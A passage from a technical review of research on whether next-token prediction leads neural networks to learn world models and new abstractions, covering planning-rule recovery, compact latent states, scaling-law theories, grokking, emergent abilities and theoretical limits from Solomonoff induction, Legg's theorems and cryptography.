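| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network with access to more positions predicted better, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. This more accurate network learned Kepler's description, while restricting the network produced Newton's. Similarly, in the cellular-automaton experiments, the available computing power determined which concepts were useful.

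The restriction suited this simulation because every star had the same mass. Two positions show where a planet is and how fast it is moving, but not how strongly an unfamiliar star attracts it. With stars of different masses, the network would have needed at least a third position. Choosing the restriction also required knowing what kind of law to look for, which a scientist studying an unexplained system would not know.

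### Rules recovered from lists of actions

A world model should also help with planning. Núñez-Molina, Gómez and Geffner (2025), in *From Next Token Prediction to (STRIPS) World Models*, tested this on puzzles such as stacking blocks and delivering packages. STRIPS is a language for describing actions by what must be true beforehand and what they change. For example, to stack block A on block B, a robot must be holding A, and B must have nothing on top of it. Afterwards, A is on B and the robot's hand is empty.

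In one study, transformers were trained on 100,000 sequences of actions, with labels showing which actions were possible at each point. In most puzzles, the sequences were up to 50 steps long. The networks were given information about the first and last states but not about those in between. Standard transformers classified almost all the training sequences correctly, but on sequences of up to 200 block-stacking actions, they got only 24% to 36% entirely right. The scoring is strict, since one mistake makes the whole sequence count as wrong. Still, a transformer whose attention favoured the most recent relevant action got 99.8% right.

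The researchers then queried the standard transformers about which facts were true after each step of the short sequences, and derived rules from the outputs. A fact counted as a requirement for an action if it was true at least 95% of the time before that action, and the most common change counted as the action's effect. An ordinary planning program using these rules solved every test problem in four of the five puzzles and 98% in the fifth. Rules derived in the same way from the longer sequences were nearly useless.

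The networks tracked short sequences accurately enough for the researchers to recover the exact rules, but could not apply what they had learned to longer ones. This doesn't show that the networks represented the rules themselves, because the researchers supplied the form of the rules and removed occasional errors by taking the most common answer. The training data also labelled impossible actions, which ordinary text rarely does.

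Building the form of the rules into the network did not solve the problem. Núñez-Molina and colleagues designed a transformer that could represent any set of STRIPS rules exactly, but it needed more data than the more general design, and gradient descent sometimes failed to fit it even to the training sequences.

### Training for a compact state

A transformer can look back at every earlier token whenever it makes a prediction, so it has little need to summarise the past in one place. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) tried to change this with NextLat, the method introduced in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*. NextLat adds a second task to next-token prediction, in which a small extra network predicts the transformer's next internal state from its current state and the next token. Teoh and colleagues proved that if a transformer does both tasks perfectly, each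 state contains everything from the past that is needed to predict the future, which makes it a belief state in the sense used above.

They tested the method on 91 million simulated taxi journeys through Manhattan, described turn by turn. In earlier work led by Keyon Vafa, transformers trained on such journeys had predicted legal turns almost perfectly, yet the street maps reconstructed from their predictions contained impossible roads. In the new test, every network's top prediction was always a legal turn, but other measures separated them:

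| Measure | Next token only | Eight tokens ahead | NextLat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid routes between new pairs of places | 97.0% | 98.1% | 98.7% |
| Valid routes despite frequent random detours | 85% | 95% | 95% |
| Same continuation after two routes to the same junction | 65% | 64% | 71% |
| Effective number of dimensions in the internal state | 160 | 58 | 53 |

NextLat came closest to a true map, for which the first three figures would be 100%. But training the network to predict eight tokens ahead worked equally well with detours and produced an almost equally compact state, so much of the benefit may come from any training to predict further ahead. Even with NextLat, the network often continued two journeys differently when they had reached the same junction and had the same destination.

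The benefits were smaller on ordinary text. Teoh and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. The better of two NextLat versions averaged 59.2% on a set of language tests, compared with 58.8% for ordinary training, even though its prediction loss was about 0.03 nats per token higher. The gain in test scores is too small to show that the more compact state caused it.

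### Tangled or separate parts

Good predictions can also come from a badly organised network. Akarsh Kumar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* that gradient descent tends to build "fractured entangled" representations, which handle one concept in several unconnected places (fractured) and mix concepts that should be independent (entangled).

Kumar and colleagues' main evidence comes from small networks that draw pictures. People had bred some of these networks on a website by repeatedly choosing the images they liked. The researchers used gradient descent to train other networks to draw the same images. The outputs were nearly identical, but changing one number in a bred network could open or close a skull's mouth, while similar changes in the trained networks tended to distort the whole picture. If large models have the same fault, they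 could reach low loss while learning concepts that are hard to extend or recombine. Some of the findings on Othello and Manhattan fit this view, since those networks gave good answers without a single coherent representation of the board or the streets.

In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) present the strongest evidence against a general tendency to represent separate processes jointly. They combined the outputs of five hidden processes at each step into one of 432 tokens, with nothing to indicate that a token had parts. A network would need 242 dimensions to track every combination of hidden states, but only ten to track each process separately.

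During training, the transformers' activations shrank to about ten effective dimensions and represented the five processes separately. Tracking the combinations would have taken 135 dimensions by the same measure. Larger networks with ample room for all the combinations behaved similarly. When the researchers added dependencies between the processes, the networks still learned separate representations early in training, although this made their predictions less accurate, and only later added dimensions for the dependencies.

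This shows that gradient descent can favour separate concepts even when the data don't label them. It doesn't fully answer Kumar and colleagues, because the processes in the main test really were independent, and a tidy arrangement of beliefs doesn't reveal whether the network computes each one in a single place. Results from small networks that draw pictures also don't show how large language models are organised. Together, the two studies indicate that tangling is a real risk of training by gradient descent, but not inevitable.

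### What separates success from failure

Variety in the data matters because a network has little reason to represent something that never changes. The amount needed depends on how the data are presented. Liu and colleagues measured this with networks that had to learn which of their coordinate tokens were neighbours. The error in the learned map fell as the number of training tokens D grew, and rose with the number of intervals V:

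1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × D^−1.15 × V^1.33

According to this formula, dividing the line into ten times as many intervals requires about 14 times as much data for an equally good map. A predictor that seems unable to learn an abstraction may therefore need only more examples or a better way of presenting them.

Shortcuts are a harder problem, because once a network has learned one, the loss may provide little further guidance. Teoh and colleagues used a task in which several paths lead outwards from a central point. The input lists all the connections in random order, and the network has to write out the path from the centre to a given end point. During training the network is given the correct path so far, so after the first step it can look up which point is connected to the current one. Only the first step requires tracing the path back from the end point.

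With five paths, a network that learns only the lookup has a loss of about 2.3 bits on the first step and predicts every later step perfectly. When it has to find a path by itself, it succeeds only one time in five. Networks trained on the next token alone struggled with this task, while those trained with NextLat solved nearly all the problems. Planning ahead would have lowered the next-token loss, but 200,000 examples of ordinary training were not enough for the networks to learn it.

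Some tasks also require many dependent steps. A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many such steps it can take before making a prediction, whereas a recurrent network updates a running state at every token. Vafa and colleagues compared the two on a walk along a line with five positions. A recurrent network scored 0.78 for treating identical positions alike and 0.92 for telling different ones apart, while the transformer scored 0.48 and 0.68. The recurrent networks had no such clear advantage on Othello.

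A transformer can gain extra steps of computation by writing out intermediate results, which nearly doubled accuracy on Abreu and colleagues' two-step questions. But extra steps help only if the network has learned to use them. Teoh and colleagues tested networks on a puzzle that involves combining given numbers to reach a target, and gave each network eight blank tokens in which to compute before answering. The network trained only to predict the next token solved 33% of the puzzles, and the best NextLat version solved 59%. Most of the false equations came at the final step, where a network that had not planned ahead could reach the target only by getting the arithmetic wrong.

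## Smooth loss and sudden abilities

The average loss of large language models falls smoothly as their size and data increase. But a network that begins to plan ahead, or learns any other new concept, should predict better from then on, so one might expect a visible drop in its loss. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) counts such breaks in scaling as possible evidence of emergence, a term it reserves for success at a task combined with new coarse-grained representations inside the network. Unless large language models learn no new abstractions, they must learn them either gradually or in jumps that the average hides.

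### Many jumps in one smooth curve

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, explain how an average could conceal them. They suppose that predicting text draws on a long list of separate facts and skills, which they call quanta. A model has either learned a quantum or not, and it learns the most useful ones first. The share of predictions that need the k-th quantum falls as a power of k:

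p(k) ∝ k^−(α + 1), where α is a positive constant

Suppose that predicting each token requires exactly one skill, and that lacking it adds one bit to the loss on that token. Suppose also that skill k is needed for 1/(k(k + 1)) of the tokens, so that the shares are a half, a sixth, a twelfth and so on, adding up to 1. A model that has learned the first n skills then has an average loss 1/(n + 1) bits above the floor.

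| Latest skill learned | Share of tokens that need it | Average loss above the floor (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1/6 | 0.333 |
| 3 | 1/12 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 1/20 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 1/90 | 0.1 |
| 99 | 1/9,900 | 0.01 |

When the model learns skill 99, its loss on the tokens that need that skill drops by one bit, but its average loss drops by only about 0.0001 bits. That drop is too small to see on a graph, so the curve looks smooth although it consists entirely of jumps.

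In general, the loss above the floor is proportional to n^−α. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n grows in proportion to the size of the model, so this loss follows a power law in size. The amount of data needed grows faster than n. Suppose that a model must see 1,000 examples of a skill to learn it. In the example above, it needs 90,000 tokens to learn the ninth skill and 9.9 million to learn the 99th, so a tenfold fall in the loss above the floor takes 110 times as much data.

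Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task to test whether real networks behave this way. Each input contained 100 random bits and a label identifying one of 500 subtasks. For each subtask, the network had to determine whether an odd number of the three bits assigned to it were 1s. The frequencies of the subtasks followed a power law, so some were much more common than others. As the researchers increased the data or the size of the network, the average loss fell as a smooth power law, while individual subtasks went abruptly from unsolved to solved, roughly from most to least common.

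The quantization model assumes an endless list of skills, like the endless series of rules that could fit into a finite gap above the floor. Later skills are rarer but not necessarily deeper. An abstraction that improved prediction across a wide range of text would come near the top of the list, so a new level of understanding that arrives late must be either narrow in its uses or hard to learn. The quantization model doesn't account for how hard a skill is to learn.

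### Whether language divides into skills

The artificial task was designed to have separate skills. To look for separate skills in language, Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of the Pythia models on about ten million individual tokens. These open models have 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, not counting embeddings. The loss dropped sharply at a particular model size on some tokens, but on most it improved at several sizes, which the researchers attribute to those tokens depending on several skills at once.

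A smooth loss curve could plausibly be the sum of many small steps, each from learning a separate skill, since predicting a word in a chemistry paper may take grammar, a sense of the topic and a particular fact. But this hypothesis is hard to refute, because enough small steps can reproduce any gradual curve. Researchers found some more direct evidence by using models' gradients to group tokens that seemed to rely on the same skill. The frequencies of these groups roughly followed a power law with the expected exponent, though this finding is tentative.

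Even if the hypothesis is right, the loss curve is a poor guide to how many skills remain. For the first six Pythia models, the loss fell as a power of model size, with an exponent of 0.083. If that exponent is right, halving the reducible loss would take about 4,200 times as many skills. But Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, warn that leaving the entropy floor out of a fit can make the exponent less than half its proper value. Hoffmann and colleagues used a formula that includes a floor and obtained an exponent of 0.34, which would require about eight times as many skills.

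### Other explanations of scaling laws

Several other theories trace scaling laws to the statistics of the data. *Neural scaling laws rooted in the data distribution* describes two cases. Natural data may form clusters whose sizes follow a power law, which corresponds to the discrete skills of the quantization model. Or it may form a single continuous surface, which a network approximates more and more finely without learning separate skills.

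*From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) starts from the observation that a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank. Under certain assumptions, the vocabulary of a text then grows as a power of its length, and the text's total entropy and the loss of a model with limited resources follow similar laws. This traces the scaling law to a power law in the entropy of language, but the origin of that power law remains unexplained.

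A more testable theory comes from *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language*, which explains the gain from extra data by how far back a model can usefully look. To use a token n places back, a model must detect its correlation with the next token. That correlation weakens as n^−β, while the random error in an estimate from P tokens of data shrinks as P^−½. The model's reach therefore grows as P^(1/2β). The entropy that remains above the floor falls with reach as n^−γ, which gives

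loss above the floor ∝ P^(−γ/2β)

The researchers measured β and γ and predicted exponents of 0.185 for a collection of simple stories and 0.141 for Wikipedia articles. Both predictions agreed with the loss curves of transformers trained on those texts. The researchers had not adjusted any constant to fit the curves, so the agreement is stronger evidence than a good fit after the fact. On the Wikipedia figures, doubling a model's reach takes about 3.7 times as much text. However, the reach in these experiments was only a few tens of tokens, and the theory assumes that a model quickly learns to use whatever lies within its reach, which may not hold for reasoning over a long document.

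Barkeshli and colleagues showed that a scaling law doesn't require a power law in the data. They made a random network of about 8,000 points and 50,000 connections, generated random walks along those connections, and trained small transformers to predict the next point. The loss followed power laws in both model size and amount of data about as closely as it does for language. The task amounts to learning a table of which points are connected, so loss can follow a smooth power law even when learning involves no higher concepts and ends once the table is complete.

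Yizhou Liu (2026), in *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*, attributes the power laws mainly to the design of the networks. A language model stores far more features than it has dimensions, so the features interfere with one another, and the loss from this interference shrinks in proportion to 1/width. The model's layers mostly refine the same estimate, and averaging over them leaves a second part of the loss, proportional to 1/depth. The way the model turns its outputs into probabilities slows training, which leaves a third part that shrinks as the inverse cube root of training time. Together, these parts imply exponents near 1/3 for both model size and data, close to the 0.34 and 0.28 that Hoffmann and colleagues measured.

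Liu expects these exponents to be largely independent of the data, but other experiments count against this. The exponents for stories and Wikipedia differed, and when Barkeshli and colleagues trained models on increasingly simplified imitations of language, the exponent for model size changed steadily. The training conditions were not the same, so the results may conflict less than they seem to. Still, many mechanisms can produce a power law, so the shape of the curve is weak evidence of what a model is learning.

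### How a network learned to add on a circle

The best-understood case of a sudden change comes from modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number p. If p is 113, then 100 + 50 gives 37, because 150 − 113 = 37. There are 113² = 12,769 possible pairs. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) describes training a network on a random 30% of them, about 3,830 pairs, and testing it on the rest.

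In 2022, Power and colleagues reported a phenomenon that researchers call grokking. A network soon answers every training pair correctly but does badly on unseen pairs, so it has apparently memorised the answers. Training continues on the same pairs, with little visible change for a long time. Then accuracy on the unseen pairs climbs abruptly to nearly 100%.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what one such network had learned. It treats each number as an angle, so that adding numbers becomes turning around a circle. For a frequency w, which is a whole multiple of 2π/113, the network represents a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), and does the same for b. It then combines them using the rules of trigonometry:

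cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Finally, the network gives each possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)). This score is largest when c equals a + b or differs from it by a multiple of 113, so no separate division step is needed. With the lowest frequency alone, a neighbouring answer would score 0.998 and the correct one 1. The network adds the scores from several frequencies, whose peaks coincide only at the correct answer.

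Nanda and colleagues used this knowledge to follow the algorithm during training, and divided its development into three phases. The network first memorises the training pairs. It then gradually builds the circular algorithm, while the memorised answers still dominate its output. Finally, it removes the memorising components. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) compares the effect of the memorising components to noise that hampers the general method. It places the jump in test performance in this last phase, after the components responsible for the jump have formed.

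The angles meet the criterion for a new level better than most examples do, since they appear nowhere in the training data and let the network answer correctly for pairs it has never seen. The network learned them gradually, before its performance suddenly changed. Someone who saw only the test results would think the network learned them later than it did.

### Grokking since 2023, and in large models

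*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) later found the same idea in a network that receives numbers as pictures and draws the answer. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found it in modular multiplication, where the network's method had long looked messy.

Replacing numbers with exponents turns multiplication into addition. If p is 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3 after removing multiples of 7, with 3² = 2, 3³ = 6 and 3⁵ = 5. To multiply 2 by 6, one adds the exponents 2 and 3 to get 3⁵, which is 5. The network had learned to do this, so it could multiply by turning around a circle too. Earlier researchers had analysed it in terms suited to addition and seen a dense mixture of frequencies. In terms suited to multiplication, only a few frequencies mattered. An abstraction inside a network can therefore look like disorder to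 researchers who don't already have the right concept for it.

Other work has made the delay look less fundamental. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) analyses a simple model exactly and finds that the delay depends on the network's starting values, the strength of the pattern, the penalty on large parameters and the amount of data per dimension. Even when the model has nearly the right value for the pattern, the remaining effects of fitting irrelevant details can delay or prevent good test results. According to *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), the range of network sizes that consistently show a delay narrows as p increases. When p was 193, 197 or 199, no size tested showed a delay in all ten runs.

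The conditions for grokking are also unusual. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) points out that these small networks see the same clean examples thousands of times, whereas a large language model sees a mixed collection of web text roughly once. The large model has no long period of perfect training scores and poor test scores, so researchers have to redefine grokking before they can look for it.

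Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, tracked when a model meets particular phrases during pretraining. They took pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar and picked out the shortest phrase in each that contained the difference. For five kinds of grammatical rule, the model generalised only after a delay. Most of the improvement in compressing held-out phrases came during that delay, and the model's internal representation of the rule became a better predictor of which sentence was grammatical. This is good evidence that delayed learning of rules occurs in ordinary pretraining, but the study covers familiar points of grammar and doesn't show whether the same happens with concepts that would be new to a large model. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024) speculates that different training settings could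 make very large models grok much more generally, but rates its proposal as unlikely.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers noticed sudden changes in large models before they could look for the causes inside them. In 2022, Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Their examples included following a logical argument, judging statements about sport and understanding figures of speech. As scale increased, scores stayed near chance over a wide range and then rose steeply.

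Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the steepness can come from the scoring. Suppose an answer has ten digits and the test gives credit only if all are right. As in janus's example of a task with 100 steps, small gains in accuracy then have large effects. Going from 80% to 99% accuracy per digit raises the score from 11% to 90%, even if accuracy per digit rose steadily. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin recount in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (2024) that the jumps in arithmetic by GPT models disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues counted wrong tokens instead of marking the whole answer right or wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues could also produce apparent jumps in vision models by choosing a strict enough score.

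This convincingly explains many of the reported jumps, and it is a reason to distrust any claim of emergence that rests on a single all-or-nothing test. But it can't explain every sudden change. In modular addition, the loss on unseen pairs drops sharply even though loss gives partial credit. A smooth score also doesn't prove that a model has kept the same method. A model's accuracy per digit could rise steadily while it replaces memorised sums with a procedure for carrying, just as the circular algorithm grew steadily inside the modular addition network.

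A third position is that the jumps depend on the loss. Du and colleagues reported in 2024 that some abilities appear only once a model's pretraining loss falls below a certain value. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, who review this debate in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025), treat such thresholds as real structural breaks, unlike the apparent breaks that come from scoring. The finding by Du and colleagues fits the quantization model, in which the loss reflects how far a model has progressed through the list of skills. But researchers can locate a threshold only after some model has crossed it.

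Rushing and Gomez-Lavin think the main weakness of the scaling hypothesis is that its strong version can't be tested. The weak version holds that loss falls as a power law, which gives exact predictions that could turn out false. The strong version holds that new abilities appear unexpectedly as the loss falls, but it doesn't specify which abilities or when, so no result could refute it. By that standard, anyone who hopes further training will bring a new level of understanding would need to predict what that level would enable.

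### Forecasting scores on known tasks

For abilities that people already know how to test, forecasts have become fairly good. Krajewski and colleagues, most of them at Apple, trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and fitted the accuracy Q on each of twelve benchmarks directly to the training compute C:

−log Q = A/C^a

A and a are constants for each benchmark. For multiple-choice tests, the researchers first rescaled the scores so that guessing counts as zero. They fitted the formula to smaller runs and predicted the results of runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error was 2 percentage points, and the largest was 5.6, on school mathematics problems. OpenAI had extrapolated further for GPT-4, predicting its average success on programming problems from models that used at most a thousandth of the compute. But success on individual problems did not always rise with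 scale.

These results refute the claim that abilities are generally unpredictable, but they have little bearing on abilities that haven't appeared yet. Krajewski and colleagues fitted their formula only to runs that scored at least 5 points above chance, because lower scores were too noisy. The formula therefore applies only after models have started to succeed at a task, and can't be used to predict when a task that every current model fails will become possible.

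Average loss is a weak basis for forecasting a model's accuracy on particular tasks. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of predicting a model's later accuracy on 66 tasks, including some where accuracy levels off or falls with scale. The usual method, which fits an S-shaped curve that converts average loss into accuracy, missed by 3.56 points on average, even though the researchers gave it the model's true future loss. A neural network missed by 1.99 points when given the model's accuracy over the first fifth of training and the probabilities the model gave to individual tokens.

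Hu and colleagues also trained two versions of their predictor, one on past accuracies alone and one on past accuracies plus the average token probability. The version without the average did better on eight of the ten benchmarks they list separately. Two models with the same average can do well on different tokens, and the average discards this difference. The models tested had at most 12 billion parameters, but averaging would lose this information for a model of any size.

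### How large a jump could go unnoticed

How closely a scaling formula fits measured losses gives a rough limit on the size of a jump that could go unnoticed. Liu's formula matches the losses of Hoffmann and colleagues' better models with an average error of 0.4%, or 0.008 nats for a loss of 2 nats per token. If a model suddenly learned a concept that saved one bit on about one token in 90, its loss would fall by no more than this error. In a training set of 1.4 trillion tokens, one in 90 is about 16 billion tokens, probably far more than all the text on advanced mathematics.

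A smooth loss curve is therefore good evidence against a sudden improvement across most of what a model reads, but not against a jump in a specialised field or a broad concept that spreads gradually from one kind of text to another. A departure from the curve also doesn't prove that a model has learned a new concept. The largest Pythia model did not fit the trend of the other six, and Michaud and colleagues left it out of their fit without suggesting that it had reached a new level of understanding.

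Measuring loss separately on different kinds of text, or on individual tokens, would reveal smaller jumps. Measurements inside the network could reveal a concept before it affects performance, as they did for modular addition. But Nanda and colleagues could measure the growth of the circular algorithm only because they knew what to look for from analysing a finished network. For a concept that no person or model yet has, researchers have no such measure, and no test set to show when a model learns it.

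## What theory says about unlimited improvement in prediction

Mathematicians can study whether a predictor ever runs out of things to learn, even without a way to measure progress towards unknown concepts. The answer depends on the source of the data and on the predictor's computing power. If the data come from a single source that follows a simple law, an ideal predictor soon has almost nothing left to learn. But for every predictor that a computer can run, there is some source that another predictor would predict better.

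### How much one source can teach

Solomonoff induction, the ideal predictor described earlier, blends the predictions of all possible programs, with a weight of about 2⁻ⁿ for a program of n bits. Suppose that a source follows a computable law μ, meaning that some program can calculate the probability of each next symbol, and that the shortest such program has K bits. The blend M includes that program, so for any stretch of data x

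M(x) ≥ 2^−K × μ(x)

The total loss on x is −log₂ of the probability that the predictor gave it. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

total loss of M − total loss of μ ≤ K bits

Hutter's *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* derives this limit on the expected excess loss, up to a constant that doesn't depend on the length of the data. However much data the ideal predictor receives from the source, not knowing the law adds at most about K bits to its total expected loss.

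Suppose a program of 1,000 bits, about two lines of code, produces an endless sequence of 0s and 1s without randomness. A predictor that used this program would have no loss, so the ideal predictor's total loss is at most about 1,000 bits, however long the sequence runs. It loses at least one bit each time it gives the correct symbol a probability of ½ or less, so it can do this only about 1,000 times. Its average loss is at most about 0.001 bits per symbol over the first million symbols, and a millionth of a bit over the first billion. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives a related limit for sequences without randomness, which is that the predictor's probabilities for the correct symbols fall short of 1 by a total of at most the program's length in bits times ln 2, or about 693 here.

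Hutter also bounds the number of wrong guesses on noisy sources, for predictors that guess at random according to their own probabilities. If a predictor that knows the law makes E mistakes, the ideal predictor makes fewer than H + √(2EH) additional mistakes, where H is about K × ln 2. If K is 1,000 and E is a million, the bound is about 38,000 additional mistakes, or less than 4% of E.

Language models learn from collections of separate texts, which the original theory doesn't naturally describe. Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, extends the result to such collections and shows that the average excess loss falls to zero as a collection grows. Young also notes that K depends on the programming language, and that a bad enough choice of language makes the limit arbitrarily large.

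Progress in predicting one fixed source with a simple law therefore runs out. The implication for human writing is much less clear. A program that gave the right probabilities for text might have to describe languages, people and much of the world they write about. If that description took 10¹⁵ bits, we could infer nothing from the limit about a model trained on fewer bits.

### What a tiny shortfall can hide

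Real models can at best approximate the ideal predictor. In *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, Li and Teng (2026) study a predictor whose total loss exceeds the ideal predictor's by a small amount η, averaged over all sources, with simple ones counting most. On a single source of complexity K, the extra loss can be as large as roughly η × 2^K.

Their proof constructs a predictor that fails in this way. Take a source with K of about 30, whose opening symbols have a probability of 2⁻³⁰ under the ideal blend. The new predictor copies the ideal one everywhere except after that opening, where it treats the next million symbols as coin flips. Each of these predictions adds at most one bit to the loss, and the opening occurs about once in a billion cases, so the average total loss rises by less than a thousandth of a bit. On that source, however, the new predictor loses a million bits over those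 symbols, while the ideal predictor would lose only a few dozen bits in all.

A model can therefore come extremely close to the lowest possible loss and still lack an ability that matters in rare situations. If a family of tasks makes up a share λ of the training data, the limit on the model's error for that family includes a term proportional to η/λ. Raising the share from one in a million to one in a hundred makes this term 10,000 times smaller if the overall shortfall stays the same. Li and Teng see this as a reason to add examples of rare but important tasks.

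### A sequence to defeat any predictor

No computer can run Solomonoff's predictor exactly, and the computer scientist Shane Legg proved that no program can do the same job. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) considers programs that read a sequence of 0s and 1s and always return a guess at the next symbol. They have unlimited time, memory and data. A predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes.

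Since a predictor p is a program, another program can use it to generate a sequence that p predicts wrongly at every step. This second program runs p on the symbols written so far, starting with none, and writes the opposite of p's prediction as the next symbol. It is longer than p by only a small constant.

| What the predictor guesses | The sequence that defeats it |
|---|---|
| The commonest symbol so far (0 if tied) | 1010101010… |
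| The symbol two places back (0 at the start) | 1100110011… |
| The symbol four places back (0 at the start) | 1111000011… |

A predictor that looks two places back can master 1010…, and one that looks four places back can master 1100… as well. A better predictor might learn every repeating pattern and so master all the sequences in the table. The procedure would then produce a sequence that never repeats.

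Giving probabilities instead of firm guesses doesn't help the predictor, because the procedure can write whichever symbol the predictor assigns the lower probability. The predictor then loses at least about one bit on every symbol. The sequence contains no randomness, so its entropy floor is zero, and a predictor that used the procedure would make no mistakes. For every computable predictor, therefore, another computable predictor does far better on some source.

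A model can get better at prediction without learning anything worth knowing. For example, someone could produce text by running a language model and always writing down the token to which it assigns the lowest probability. A newer model could predict this text perfectly if it included a copy of the old model and an instruction to choose the least likely token, but it would have learned only which tokens the old model rates as improbable.

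### Why strong predictors can't be simple

No computable predictor can learn every computable sequence, so Legg asks what it takes to learn all those with a complexity of up to n bits. Suppose that a predictor p learns them all. There is still a computable sequence that p fails to learn, and its complexity must be more than n. A program only slightly longer than p can produce that sequence, so the complexity of p must be at least about n.

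Legg also shows that a predictor of about this size exists. Of all the programs of up to n bits, some number h produce endless sequences, and the rest halt or get stuck. To predict the next symbol, the predictor runs all the programs side by side until h of them have produced enough output. It then copies the next symbol from one whose output matches the data so far. After enough symbols, only correct programs still match. No general method can calculate h, so the predictor has to contain it from the start, and this accounts for most of its length. For n = 1,000, the predictor needs about 1,021 bits plus a constant.

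A simple predictor can learn some very complex sequences. For example, one that always guesses 0 will learn a sequence of a million random symbols followed by 0s forever. But Legg proves that for every n, there is a sequence with a complexity of about n that no predictor shorter than n can learn.

Such sequences are very slow to compute. If some program computes the nth symbol of a sequence in fewer than 2ⁿ steps for all large enough n, one fixed, short predictor can learn that sequence. The predictor runs every program of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps and copies the output of one that matches the symbols so far. Any program that computes a hard sequence must therefore keep reaching or exceeding 2ⁿ steps. That is already about 10³⁰ steps at the hundredth symbol, so no realistic source of data could produce such a sequence for long.

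This greatly weakens the case for endless progress by predictors with unlimited time, since a single short program could learn everything that any practical source produces. But that program is impractical, because after only 50 symbols it could need about 5 × 10³⁰ steps to make its next guess. Once the predictor also has a time limit, there is again no final predictor. If a predictor spends a second on each guess, a sequence that always does the opposite can defeat it. Reversing a guess takes almost no computing, so that sequence takes barely more than a second per symbol to produce. Legg notes that the theorem about complexity also holds for measures that count time or memory.

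### What mathematics can't certify

Legg's last theorem applies to any consistent formal system that can express the claim that a given predictor learns all sequences of complexity up to n. Each such system has a threshold m. For every n above m, the system can't prove this claim about any predictor, although predictors that learn all these sequences exist.

The reasoning resembles Chaitin's theorem on Kolmogorov complexity. If the system contained such a proof for a large n, a short program could check every possible proof in turn until it found one, then print the predictor named in it. The program's length would be a constant plus the roughly log₂ n bits needed to specify n. The predictor would therefore have a very short description, but by the earlier theorem its complexity must be at least about n. Legg estimates that m would be around 1,000 for reasonable choices of formal system and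 programming language.

Legg concludes from this that mathematics can't be used to discover very powerful predictors, and that developing them must become mainly experimental. The theorem rules out proving how much a predictor can learn, but it doesn't stop developers from building a powerful one without such a proof, as they already do when they train a network.

If a short program produces a predictor with millions of bits of Kolmogorov complexity, nearly all of those bits must come from data or random numbers. Without either, the program can only reach results that are fully specified by the program itself and the number of steps it ran, and even 10³⁰ steps add only about 100 bits to that description. But Kolmogorov complexity ignores how long a program takes to run, so this limit doesn't rule out computation making a predictor more useful.

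### Data that stay random to any efficient learner

Some sources with very short laws look like pure noise to any efficient learner, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. The evidence for such sources depends on the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but which no efficient program can reverse except with negligible probability. Modern cryptography relies on the assumption that these functions exist, but *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) lists whether secure cryptography is possible among the fundamental unsolved problems of computer science.

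If one-way functions exist, so do cryptographic pseudorandom generators. These programs stretch a short random seed into a long string that no efficient test can tell from coin flips. Finzi and colleagues proved that n bits of this output have almost n bits of time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity for efficient observers.

For example, a generator might stretch a seed of 256 random bits into a million bits. The output has at most 256 bits of entropy, so a perfect predictor would lose no more than 0.000256 bits per symbol on average. Solomonoff's predictor would do nearly as well, because the generator is a short program. An efficient learner would lose almost exactly one bit per symbol however long it trained, even though nearly all of that loss is reducible in principle. The generators that Tao and Barkeshli's transformers learned to predict were small and weren't designed to resist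 this kind of attack.

If one-way functions exist, no efficient predictor can work for all purposes. *Non-Trivial Zero-Knowledge Implies One-Way Functions* (2026) defines universal extrapolation as taking the output of any efficient program and sampling the random choices that could have produced it, with nearly the right probabilities. According to *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* (2020), Impagliazzo and Levin showed in 1990 that this is infeasible exactly when one-way functions exist.

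Goldberg and colleagues explain that, if cryptography is secure, no efficient learner can be sure of doing even slightly better than chance on every family of functions that small circuits can compute. A learner that could do so would beat chance on a pseudorandom function but not on a truly random one, so it could tell the two apart, which secure cryptography makes impossible. They see no contradiction with the success of machine learning, because nobody has shown that current methods work on all such functions. Narrower kinds of problem are more likely to have efficient learners.

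### What low loss does guarantee

Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, prove a more encouraging result about tests for telling a model's text from real text. Each test takes a prompt and the next k tokens as input, and might check the grammar or the steps of a calculation.

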